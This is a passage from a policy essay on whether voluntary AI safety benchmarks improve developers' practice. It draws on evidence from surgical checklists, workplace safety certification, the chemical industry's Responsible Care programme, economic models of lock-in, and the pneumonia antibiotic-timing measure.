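Now suppose that a lone non-adopter gets 5, because a month's head start wins it most of the market. Holding back is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Adopting would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Making adoption visible isn't enough on its own to change this, because a developer that knows its competitor has adopted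 still prefers 5 to 4.

The payoffs then have to change. If customers, investors or regulators impose a penalty of 2 on a developer that is alone in not adopting, its payoff falls from 5 to 3 and the game becomes an assurance game again. Any penalty above 1 would be enough to make it match a competitor that has adopted. Repetition can also help, because two developers that face the same choice at every release can each threaten to drop the safeguard if the other does. A benchmark lets them see when that happens.

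Developers' incentives probably differ from one safeguard to another. A developer has reason to protect its model weights from theft whatever its competitors do, because the weights are its own property. Delaying a release for further tests looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, at least when a competitor is close behind.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery provides the best-known evidence that a shared list of good practice can save lives. In 2008 the World Health Organization published guidelines for safe surgery, which a team of doctors and researchers condensed into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team stops to go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and the right part of the body, that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the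 past hour, and that no sponge or needle is missing.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They tracked deaths and major complications among 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. A full-time data collector at each hospital followed patients until they went home or for 30 days, whichever came first.

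The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications became less common at all eight hospitals, though the change was statistically significant at only three. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries, and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in richer countries, a drop that could be due to chance.

Better-timed antibiotics plausibly explain some of the improvement. The share of patients who received them at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, and earlier trials had shown that correct timing prevents infections. Staff at three hospitals began giving the antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. The checklist was also cheap and quick to introduce. Every hospital had it in place within a month, and even the poorest already had the necessary drugs and monitors but used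 them inconsistently.

Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so something else might have caused part of the improvement. They kept the study to less than a year to leave little time for other changes. They also considered whether staff took more care because they knew they were being watched, and found that complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room. This rules out the collector's presence as the explanation, but staff still knew that their hospital was in a study, and the checklist itself makes colleagues watch one another.

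Results from individual hospitals also show that a compliance score can be a poor measure of safety improvement. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether each patient received all six selected safety measures. At one hospital no patient did, either before or after the checklist was introduced, so a score based on all six would have shown no progress. Yet the hospital's complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop in the study. The share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Another hospital completed all six measures for 94% of patients in both periods, and its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Parts of the checklist that the researchers did not measure, such as the team briefings, may have helped, or the fall may have had another cause.

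Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, but the results were disappointing. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The checklist may still have had a small benefit, but not one close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study.

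Part of the reason is probably that Ontario's hospitals already followed most of the steps and had less room to improve, although complications also fell at all four of the richer hospitals in the earlier study, including one in Toronto. How hospitals introduced the checklist may also matter. Each of the eight hospitals in that study had a local leader for the project and the support of its management. The researchers told each hospital where its practice fell short, then provided training and visited. A government can require every hospital to use a checklist far more easily than it can provide all of this.

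AI developers could easily draw up a similar checklist to complete before releasing a model. It might include whether the testers had access to the final version and whether someone not responsible for the launch date had reviewed the results. Such a list would probably catch some careless omissions. But the surgical checklist had two advantages that an AI list would lack. Trials had already shown that some of its steps worked, and eight hospitals could count enough deaths and complications within a year to see a difference. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a list prevents an AI-assisted biological attack. It would be easier to show that an AI checklist reduces frequent problems, such as safeguards that fail soon after release.

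### Certified workplace safety

The surgical checklist prescribes particular steps, whereas OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, mostly requires a management process. An employer has to put certain procedures in place, and a certification body checks that it has done so. The standard sets no maximum number of injuries. It is therefore a closer parallel than the checklist to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI.

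A simple comparison between certified and uncertified workplaces can mislead, because safer employers may be more likely to seek certification. Suppose the factories about to be certified have eight injuries a year and the others have ten. A few years later, the certified factories have six and the others have nine. The gap is now three injuries, but two of those are a selection effect, since they existed before certification. Certification can explain at most one.

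Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, used American data to separate the two. They obtained certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies and combined them with official injury figures for individual workplaces. They then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group.

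They found both effects. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced total cases by an estimated 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%. Both effects are useful to a customer choosing a supplier, since a certified workplace is likely to be safer whatever the reason. But only the reduction after certification is evidence that a benchmark improves practice.

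Matching can't rule out every other explanation. An employer might, for example, seek certification just after appointing a more safety-minded manager, who might have reduced injuries without it. Evidence from elsewhere is also less encouraging. Among about 5,000 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely related to accident rates, and it was more common in sectors with worse records. Another study compared employers that adopted certified safety management with over 12,000 uncertified workplaces. The adopters already had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before certification, and the gap was almost the same at the three-year follow-up. This suggests that safer employers were more likely to seek certification, and that it had little further effect.

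The American result still shows that real improvements can follow a standard that lets employers choose their methods, which is encouraging for process standards in AI. But an employer that manages safety badly will soon see injuries, and will bear some of the cost in lost work and compensation. An AI developer could manage the risk of a rare catastrophe badly for years without any sign visible to it or to an auditor checking its procedures.

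### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is the closest parallel to the voluntary commitments of AI developers. The American chemical industry created it in the late 1980s, after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. The public made little distinction between Union Carbide and other chemical companies. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

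The industry's trade association drew up ten guiding principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt them. The codes set out what companies should do but left the results up to them. One required members to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

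King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants over ten years and weighted their releases by toxicity. Because large plants release more than small ones and some kinds of chemical production are dirtier than others, they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

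The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than similar companies outside the programme. Viswanathan and colleagues found the opposite selection effect for OHSAS 18001. A polluting company had a lot to gain from the industry's collective image and, without outside inspection, risked little by joining.

Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox are cautious about this result because the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. That check depends mainly on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed it. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more fully,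 which would have made them look dirtier.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after the programme began, but mostly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would count this benefit against the programme. But other things were changing too, including the new public reports on emissions, so the faster progress may have had little to do with Responsible Care.

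The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences in who joined, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used pressure from pollution regulators, which made companies more likely to join but, they argue, did not itself affect accidents at their plants. By this method, membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members instead, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest a benefit, but the first is more than four times the second, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

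The improvement may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar analysis to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. If non-members caught up by learning from members' methods, the benchmark would have spread good practice even though members no longer had an advantage.

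Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked the members. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated its test two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the required information. The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005, with renewal every three years.

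Economists then tested whether outside checks would fix a weak benchmark by comparing members with non-members before and after the change. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants.

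An early version of the emissions study found that members had, on average, cut their pollution after certification began, but that result did not hold up in the published version. Li and colleagues cited the early version in their 2014 paper, when certification seemed to have worked for pollution but not for accidents. They sensibly explained the difference by suggesting that outside checks help where a programme has been failing and add little where it already works.

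These results are consistent with the 20% fall in injuries under OHSAS 18001. In that study, certified workplaces adopted a whole management system along with the audits. Responsible Care's members had already followed their codes for more than a decade, so the later studies measure only what the audits added. According to Li and colleagues, government regulation had also caught up with the programme's requirements by 2002. An audit will not change much if the law already requires what it checks.

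The trade association gives a more favourable account. According to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, the association reported that more than 150 companies took part in 2023 and that certain emissions and injury rates fell. But emissions also fell during the years that King and Lenox studied, and they fell faster among companies outside the programme. AI companies' reports of their own progress need the same comparison with non-participants.

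### What separates the successes from the failures?

Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution, and differences in companies or enforcement can't explain this because both were the same. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, so a manager has good reason to use any advice that might prevent one, whereas much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why certification had no effect on accidents: plants may follow safety requirements out of self-interest, whether or not anyone audits them.

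AI safety practices differ in the same way. A developer loses valuable property if someone steals its model weights, and it loses customers if its product often behaves badly. Good advice and a few working examples may be enough to improve its work on these problems. If someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, nearly all the harm falls on people outside the company. A voluntary benchmark that improved developers' security might therefore do very little for their work on biological risks, and an average score across both would hide the difference.

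In the successful cases, people also had something specific to change and a way to find out whether the change had worked. Three of the eight hospitals changed where staff gave antibiotics, and the researchers could count how many patients received them on time and how many developed infections. By contrast, Responsible Care's members could satisfy its waste code without changing anything that mattered. Part of the problem was the code's wording, which a stricter audit would not have fixed. For AI, this counts against criteria that a developer can meet by having "a process" for some risk, unless the developer must also report what the process has found and what the company did about it.

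Outside pressure matters most when safety conflicts with profit. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. They cite Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had limited powers of its own, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. It twice sent the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox therefore suggest that an industry code may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge the companies.

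In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that effective programmes face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and give members a forum to revise the rules. Certification gave Responsible Care impartial checks, but the disappointing results after 2005 suggest that checks are not enough if companies can pass them without improving their results, or if little happens to those that fail.

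Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, which makes it easier for them to watch one another, but AI companies compete more fiercely. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator that took extra care was less likely to lose business to a careless one. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks. A company that expects to earn billions from an early release could treat the fines under California's SB 53 as a minor expense.

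## How can a benchmark hold a weak method in place?

When customers and regulators insist on a benchmark, a company has a reason to follow it even when that is expensive, and to keep following it after someone has found a better method. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in competing machines and technical standards, and sociologists have studied why organisations adopt practices that do little for their work. Their explanations depend on different conditions, so a remedy for one cause of entrenchment may do nothing about another.

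### When early use makes a method hard to beat

Many methods get better as more people use them, because users find and fix faults. Some also become more useful because others have chosen them. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. If many developers used the same safety test, for example, there would be more trained testers, better software, and auditors who knew how to read the results. A benchmark that names the test encourages all of this.

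In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) models what can go wrong when people choose one after another between two new technologies. Each person picks whichever gives them the higher return at that moment and then keeps it. Nobody can wait for a better version, and nobody owns either technology or can offer it at a discount.

Arthur's 1989 article on the same model includes a table of payoffs, which Liebowitz and Margolis examine in detail in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. But B improves faster and becomes the better choice after thirty adoptions. The table below keeps those figures and fills in the rest by assuming both payoffs rise steadily.

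| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. That makes A slightly better for the second person, while the payoff from B is still 4 because nobody has used it. After fifty people have chosen A, the next one gets 15 from A and would still get only 4 from B, so nobody ever chooses B. The first hundred people get a total of 1,495 from A, but would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B. Each of them made a sensible choice, but the first thirty would have had to accept a worse payoff for the others to benefit.

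In AI safety, A might be a quiz that any developer can run now, and B might be a laboratory trial that works badly until several developers have learned to run it. A benchmark written today would probably specify the quiz as good practice.

Changing course also gets harder with time. At the start, a subsidy of 6 would make the first person indifferent between A and B. After fifty adoptions of A, the same person would need 11. Arthur points out that small incentives can't correct the outcome at that stage, because they would have to close the whole gap. By this reasoning, a benchmark is easier to revise in its first few years than after a decade of use.

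Arthur also considers people with different tastes. Suppose half prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, each by 5 points, and they arrive in random order. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Once either technology is six adoptions ahead, everyone who arrives chooses it, even those who prefer the other. This takes 36 arrivals on average, and A and B are equally likely to win.

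Now suppose a benchmark names A, and this gives A a lead of three adoptions at the start. A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%, whether or not it is the better technology. The benchmark can have this effect without penalties if it comes early.

### When each company waits for another

Companies may not adopt a better method even when it is already fully developed. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) find that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when companies have incomplete information. They call this excess inertia, and find that it can't happen if companies have identical preferences and complete information.

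A hypothetical example shows why information matters. Two developers use an old test, which is worth 5 to each. If both switch to a new test, each gets 8. If only one switches, it gets 2, because auditors can't compare its results with anyone else's, and the other gets 4. If each knows that the other prefers the new test, the first can safely switch, because the second will then follow to get 8 instead of 4. The same reasoning can work for twelve companies. The last would follow the other eleven, so the eleventh, knowing this, would follow the first ten, and so on back to the first.

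But the first developer may not know what the second wants. The second may have built its software around the old test, or expect its models to do badly on the new one. Let *q* be the probability that the second will follow. Moving first is worth 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 6*q*, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above one half. If each developer puts the other's chance of following at 40%, each expects 4.4 from moving first, so both stay with the old test even if both prefer the new one.

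A benchmark can therefore help two hesitant developers adopt a safeguard together, and later make each reluctant to be the first to replace it.

Talking would solve the problem in this example, because both developers want the same thing and have no reason to lie. Talking helps less when developers want different things. A developer whose models do well on the old test may say that the new one needs further study, and its competitors can't easily tell whether the doubt is sincere.

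### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. The economic historian Paul David made it famous among economists in 1985. In his account, August Dvorak's layout from the 1930s was much better, but few typists learned it because few offices had the machines, and offices had little reason to buy machines that few typists could use. David repeated a claim that typists would recover the cost of retraining in about ten days.

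*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputes this story. The ergonomic studies it cites found that Dvorak typists were only 2.3% to 6.2% faster, whereas Apple had advertised 20% to 40%. If the smaller figures are right, most typists may have been sensible to keep the keyboard they knew.

The same economists also question a popular story about video recorders, in which Sony's Beta was the better format but lost to VHS by bad luck. Sony began selling Beta machines in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977, RCA introduced a VHS machine that could record for four hours, compared with Beta's two, and VHS was outselling Beta within months. In Arthur's model, Sony's early lead should have protected it, but buyers wanted a machine that could record whole films and football games.

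Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices often persist. This can be harmless, as when an industry settles on one of two equally good report formats. Other choices turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They call persistence a market failure only if people passed up a better, feasible alternative that they knew about or could have found. They also consider the cost of getting everyone to switch. If rewriting contracts and retraining auditors would cost more than a better test is worth, they would not call keeping the old test a market failure.

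A benchmark could entrench a weak test even if this condition isn't met, in which case Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the result a failure. This is a reason to make benchmarks easy to change from the start.

Liebowitz and Margolis mainly argue that someone can usually make money by ending a harmful lock-in. Suppose a company owns technology B in Arthur's table. It could pay the first person 6 to choose B, making up the difference between B's initial payoff of 4 and A's of 10. The second person would need 5.7, because B has already improved, and the twenty-first would need nothing. The payments total about 63, while the first hundred adopters are together 390 better off with B than with A. If the owner can charge later users for even a sixth of that gain, it recovers the payments. Lock-in therefore requires that somebody knows B is better but fails to profit from it, and that ordinary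 adopters know little beyond their own immediate payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis call these conditions very restrictive.

They also argue that people who know the whole table, and expect many adopters, will choose B from the start. They assume that everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users. With a hundred users, B would give each of them about 34 and A about 20. But if everyone else chose A, a lone user of B would get only 4, so everyone choosing A is also stable. Knowing that B is better makes it possible for everyone to choose B, but they still have to agree to do so.

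Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) conclude in *Path Dependence* that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets have no empirical support. They say less is known outside markets, and note that path dependence may seem self-evident in law because courts follow precedent. Their argument is therefore less reassuring for safety benchmarks, many of which get their influence from regulators.

A safety test also differs from a video recorder in ways that matter for their argument. Buyers could see how long a tape lasted, but a developer's customers can't see what its weapons test fails to detect. A better test may mostly protect people who never pay for it. And if researchers publish a method for anyone to use, no owner can subsidise the first users and charge later ones. A government or a charity could pay the 63 instead, but it would have to judge B's potential before many people had used it.

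### When effort follows the score

A benchmark can also hold back better methods at a single company, even when the company has no need to coordinate with others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how this can happen when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest if the tasks compete for the worker's time. A worker on a fixed salary might divide the effort more sensibly.

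Suppose a developer's safety team divides ten units of effort between documentation, which a benchmark scores, and a search for unknown risks, which it does not. The score equals the number of units spent on documentation. Safety equals the square root of the product of the two amounts, so the team needs both. The search finds new dangers, and the rest of the company relies on the documentation to know what to do about them.

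| Documentation | Search for unknown risks | Score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the team moves from an even split to nine units of documentation and one of search, its score rises from 5 to 9 and its safety falls from 5 to 3. Anyone who saw only the score would think the team had nearly doubled its safety work.

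The first unit that the team moves to documentation lowers safety only from 5 to 4.9, but later units lower it far more. How many units the team moves depends on how much the developer values the score. Let *x* be the units spent on documentation and *w* the value of one point of score, measured in points of safety. The developer wants to maximize √(*x*(10 − *x*)) + *wx*, which is largest where *w* = (*x* − 5)/√(*x*(10 − *x*)). The developer spends eight units on documentation if a point of score is worth three quarters of a point of safety, and nine if it is worth one and a third points.

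Mild pressure from a scorecard might therefore do little damage, while a contract or law that attached large rewards to the same score could do a lot. But a benchmark that nobody cares about will not improve anything.

The example assumes that the team always has ten units of effort, but executives might respond to a poor score by hiring more people. If nine tenths of the effort still went into documentation, the team would need about seventeen units to regain its original level of safety. With twenty units, eighteen on documentation and two on search, safety would be 6, so the benchmark would have helped despite distorting the work. The benchmark would also help a team that had neglected documentation. If a team spent one unit on documentation and nine on search, its safety would be 3, and moving to an even split would raise both its score and its safety.

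The team also learns less, and this loss is more worrying because it can entrench a weak method. People who look for unknown risks are also likely to find out what the existing tests miss. If only one unit of effort goes into the search, the team may never discover that its scored method is weak or develop anything better. The benchmark then keeps the method in use, even though no one is penalized for departing from it.

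Adding the search to the list of criteria would not fully solve this. SaferAI already has such a criterion, but a company could raise its mark just by documenting its search better. The quality of the search is hard to score because a team that finds nothing may have searched badly or had nothing to find.

### Copying what looks responsible

Companies sometimes adopt a method without much reason to think it works. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations take on many of their formal structures because outsiders regard them as signs of a well-run organisation. They introduced the idea of decoupling, in which an organisation keeps these structures separate from its daily work when the two conflict. An AI company might set up a risk committee that meets every quarter while product managers still decide when to release models.

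In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become alike because governments and powerful customers put pressure on them, because professionals bring the same training to every employer, and because organisations that are uncertain copy others that seem successful. Uncertainty is probably especially important in AI safety. A manager who does not know which test works best can safely choose the one that the leading developer uses. If that test misses a danger, the manager can say that the company followed accepted practice, which they could not say if they had chosen an unusual test.

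Developers' frameworks show some sign of imitation, since the early ones that METR studied all used capability thresholds. But companies may have adopted thresholds because they are a good idea. SaferAI's high peer ceiling shows that companies' specific commitments still differ a great deal, so they seem to have copied mainly the general structure.

Audits can make the problem worse, even when the auditors are honest. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in the 1990s that auditors often check an organisation's own systems of control rather than the work those systems are supposed to control. Organisations then arrange their work so that it is easy to check. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the required test on time and that an executive signed the report, but confirming that the test would have caught a dangerous model is much harder. A routine test that produces tidy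 records therefore has an advantage over an open-ended investigation by experts, even if the investigation finds more.

Decoupling leaves a company free to use something better than the method it claims to follow. But false or empty reports make it harder to learn whether the official method works. Suppose ten companies say they use a certain test and only three do. If one of the other seven has an accident, outsiders may blame the test for a failure it had no chance to prevent. If none of the ten has an accident, the test gets credit for the safety of seven companies that didn't use it.

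Developers may also gain credibility from tests they designed themselves. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI companies present their model evaluations as if these had the authority of technical standards. People trust a standard partly because experts and interested groups have negotiated it. A company's own test may not have gone through that process, but the company can still present itself as an expert on child safety or elections by publishing a test on the subject. A benchmark of practice that gives credit for running such tests would strengthen that impression and give the company a reason to defend the tests.

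But Abdu and Jacobs also describe a field in which new model evaluations appear constantly and people rarely agree on which to use. Developers can therefore choose the tests that make their models look good. A shared benchmark that required everyone to run the same test would prevent this and make the results comparable, but it would also make that test harder to replace.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers?

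Frontier developers seem better able than most companies to abandon a bad method together. There are few of them, and the larger ones can meet through the Frontier Model Forum. In Farrell and Saloner's analysis, that should reduce inertia as long as the developers want similar things. Arthur's model also fits them less well, because its adopters choose once and keep what they chose, whereas a developer tests each new AI model and can choose again a few months later.

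A developer can also run two tests at once. This lets it adopt the better one without waiting for its competitors and still give results from the old test to anyone who wants them. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, include running both among the ways to make products compatible, along with converters, following a leader, and negotiating in a standards body. For safety tests, a converter might be a study that shows what a result on the old test would mean on the new one.

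The old test would still use staff and computing time. If it took two of the safety team's ten units of effort and contributed nothing, the team could reach a safety level of at most 4 with the other eight, instead of 5. That loss matters, but the developer is no longer limited to the old test.

Competition makes it harder for developers to agree on a better method. A test that takes a month is a bigger burden for a developer trying to catch up than for one with a comfortable lead. Developers keep much of their work confidential, so they can't easily tell how much a new test would burden a competitor. A developer can also say it supports a better method without committing to use it, so such statements may not persuade anyone to adopt it first.

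A weak test may stay in use even if every developer wants to replace it. Auditors train their staff in the methods that a benchmark names, customers write those methods into contracts, and governments refer to them in laws. Suppose that an auditor, a major customer and the regulators in two countries all have to accept a new test. If each has an 80% chance of doing so within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice they will probably influence one another. One regulator's approval might quickly persuade the others, or all four might wait for somebody else to decide.

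The profit motive that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is also weaker here. An auditing firm that mastered the new test early might win clients, so it could have a reason to promote the change. But a regulator gets no share of the benefit from a better test, and may take the blame if the new test misses something the old one would have caught. Keeping the old test is therefore safer for the regulator, even if its own experts think the new one is better.

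One response is to wait until methods mature before writing them into a benchmark. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing and auditing AI systems was in its infancy and far less developed than it was for airplanes and cars. Abdu and Jacobs quote this testimony and read it as a case for delaying regulation while researchers improve the tests. Delay would lower the risk of naming a poor method too early. But in Arthur's model, a poor method can win without any benchmark, simply because the first users chose it. If other developers copy whatever the leading company does, waiting may leave the choice of method to that company.

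## What happens when the benchmark itself is wrong?

Other fields have written immature methods into benchmarks and later regretted it. In 2004, the US government began judging hospitals on how often they gave pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance encouraging organisations to require passwords with capital letters and symbols. Little evidence supported either rule. The hospital rule changed about a year after researchers published strong evidence against it, but the password rule took almost seven years.

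### Antibiotics within four hours

Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics. The evidence for giving them within a time limit came mainly from two studies of patients on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. nst (2011), in *When quality measures go bad*, cites these studies as Meehan and colleagues (1997) and Houck and colleagues (2004). *The Measurement of Time to Antibiotics for Admitted Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Pines, 2009) reports that both used existing records and found that patients who received antibiotics within four or eight hours were more likely to survive.

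Nobody had assigned these patients to early or late treatment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Patients with a fever, a cough and an obvious shadow on the chest X-ray get antibiotics quickly. Those with vaguer symptoms, perhaps because they also have heart failure, wait longer and may be more likely to die whenever treatment starts. The patients in these studies also had a known diagnosis, while emergency doctors often have to act before they have one. The surgical checklist had a time limit for antibiotics too, but surgeons know which patients are about to have an operation.

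The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services cut the original eight-hour limit to four hours in 2004, a change that NEJM Clinician calls inexplicable. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also adopted the four-hour limit, and hospitals' scores became public. Many insurers then created similar measures, as Today's Hospitalist (2008) reported, and some tied hospitals' payments to the results.

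Robert Wachter, a hospital physician, criticised the process on the blog of the Society of Hospital Medicine. Nobody had tested the measure in practice or consulted the emergency doctors who would have to follow it. Many of the people who proposed and endorsed it had also carried out the studies behind it. Wachter thought the committee members he knew were competent. But lung and infection specialists usually see pneumonia patients after someone else has diagnosed them, so they may not have realised how uncertain the diagnosis often is at first.

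The scoring made this worse. Hospitals were judged only on patients who left with a diagnosis of pneumonia, even if nobody could have recognised it when they arrived. Suppose 100 patients might have pneumonia and 60 turn out to have it. A hospital that gives all 100 antibiotics immediately scores 100%, although 40 of them didn't need the drugs. A more careful hospital doesn't treat those 40, but if ten of the 60 wait more than four hours for a clear diagnosis, it scores 83%. Needless antibiotics didn't lower a hospital's score, though they can cause side effects and encourage drug-resistant bacteria.

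Hospitals responded to the pressure. Pines describes a 2006 survey of academic emergency departments in which 41% gave priority to patients with suspected pneumonia, and 37% had policies of giving antibiotics before the X-ray results came back.

*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in the first half of 2003 and the first half of 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, which would have counted as progress on a scorecard. But the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. The paper's figures imply that doctors diagnosed 199 patients on admission in 2003 and 319 in 2005, and that only about 37 of the 120 extra patients had pneumonia. The increase in diagnoses may have had causes other than the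 push for faster treatment. The death rate did not change significantly, so the faster treatment brought no visible benefit.

Welker and colleagues found a similar problem at another hospital. After the limit fell from eight hours to four, the share of patients who met the criteria for pneumonia at discharge dropped from 62% to 54%. According to Pines, patients in both periods received their first dose in under three hours on average. So doctors' diagnoses became less accurate, and treatment was no faster.

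These before-and-after studies had no comparison hospitals, and the national effect is less clear. In a national sample of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005, doctors diagnosed pneumonia about as often after public reporting began as before. The harm may have been greatest where hospitals pushed hardest for a high score. Pines cites a study of a Medicare pay-for-performance scheme in which hospitals that did better on antibiotic timing also gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure and asthma, which antibiotics do not treat.

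Warnings had appeared by 2006. HCPLive reported on a study by Mark Metersky and colleagues, who feared that trying to meet such measures could increase antibiotic resistance and hide other illnesses. HealthDay, apparently describing the same study, reported that 22% of patients had unusual symptoms that could reasonably delay treatment. A hospital that took longer over these patients but treated all the others on time would score 78%. Many hospitals were aiming for 90%, according to NEJM Clinician. To reach that, they would have to hurry some of the uncertain cases.

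The measure's owners then extended the limit to six hours. Wachter and three colleagues called the change recent in *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (July 2008), and *Time to Antibiotics for Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2012) treats the six-hour rule as already in force in January 2008. Wachter praised the owners for listening to their critics. He thought the new limit still lacked good evidence but would do less harm.

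Pines went further in March 2009 and recommended, for the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, that hospitals stop using the measure. His review included eight studies, none of them a randomised trial. Two supported the measure, one was neutral and five counted against it, including one of his own. In both supportive studies, hospitals had made several other changes at the same time. The neutral study, from Britain, had a comparison site. The share of patients who received a suitable antibiotic within four hours rose from 33% to 56% at one site and only from 32% to 36% at the other, but survival did not improve at either.

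### Complicated passwords

Bill Burr, a NIST manager, looked for evidence on which to base the agency's password guidance, found none, and was under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*. He and his co-authors instead started from the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of how predictable ordinary English is. They acknowledged that treating passwords like English text was a big assumption.

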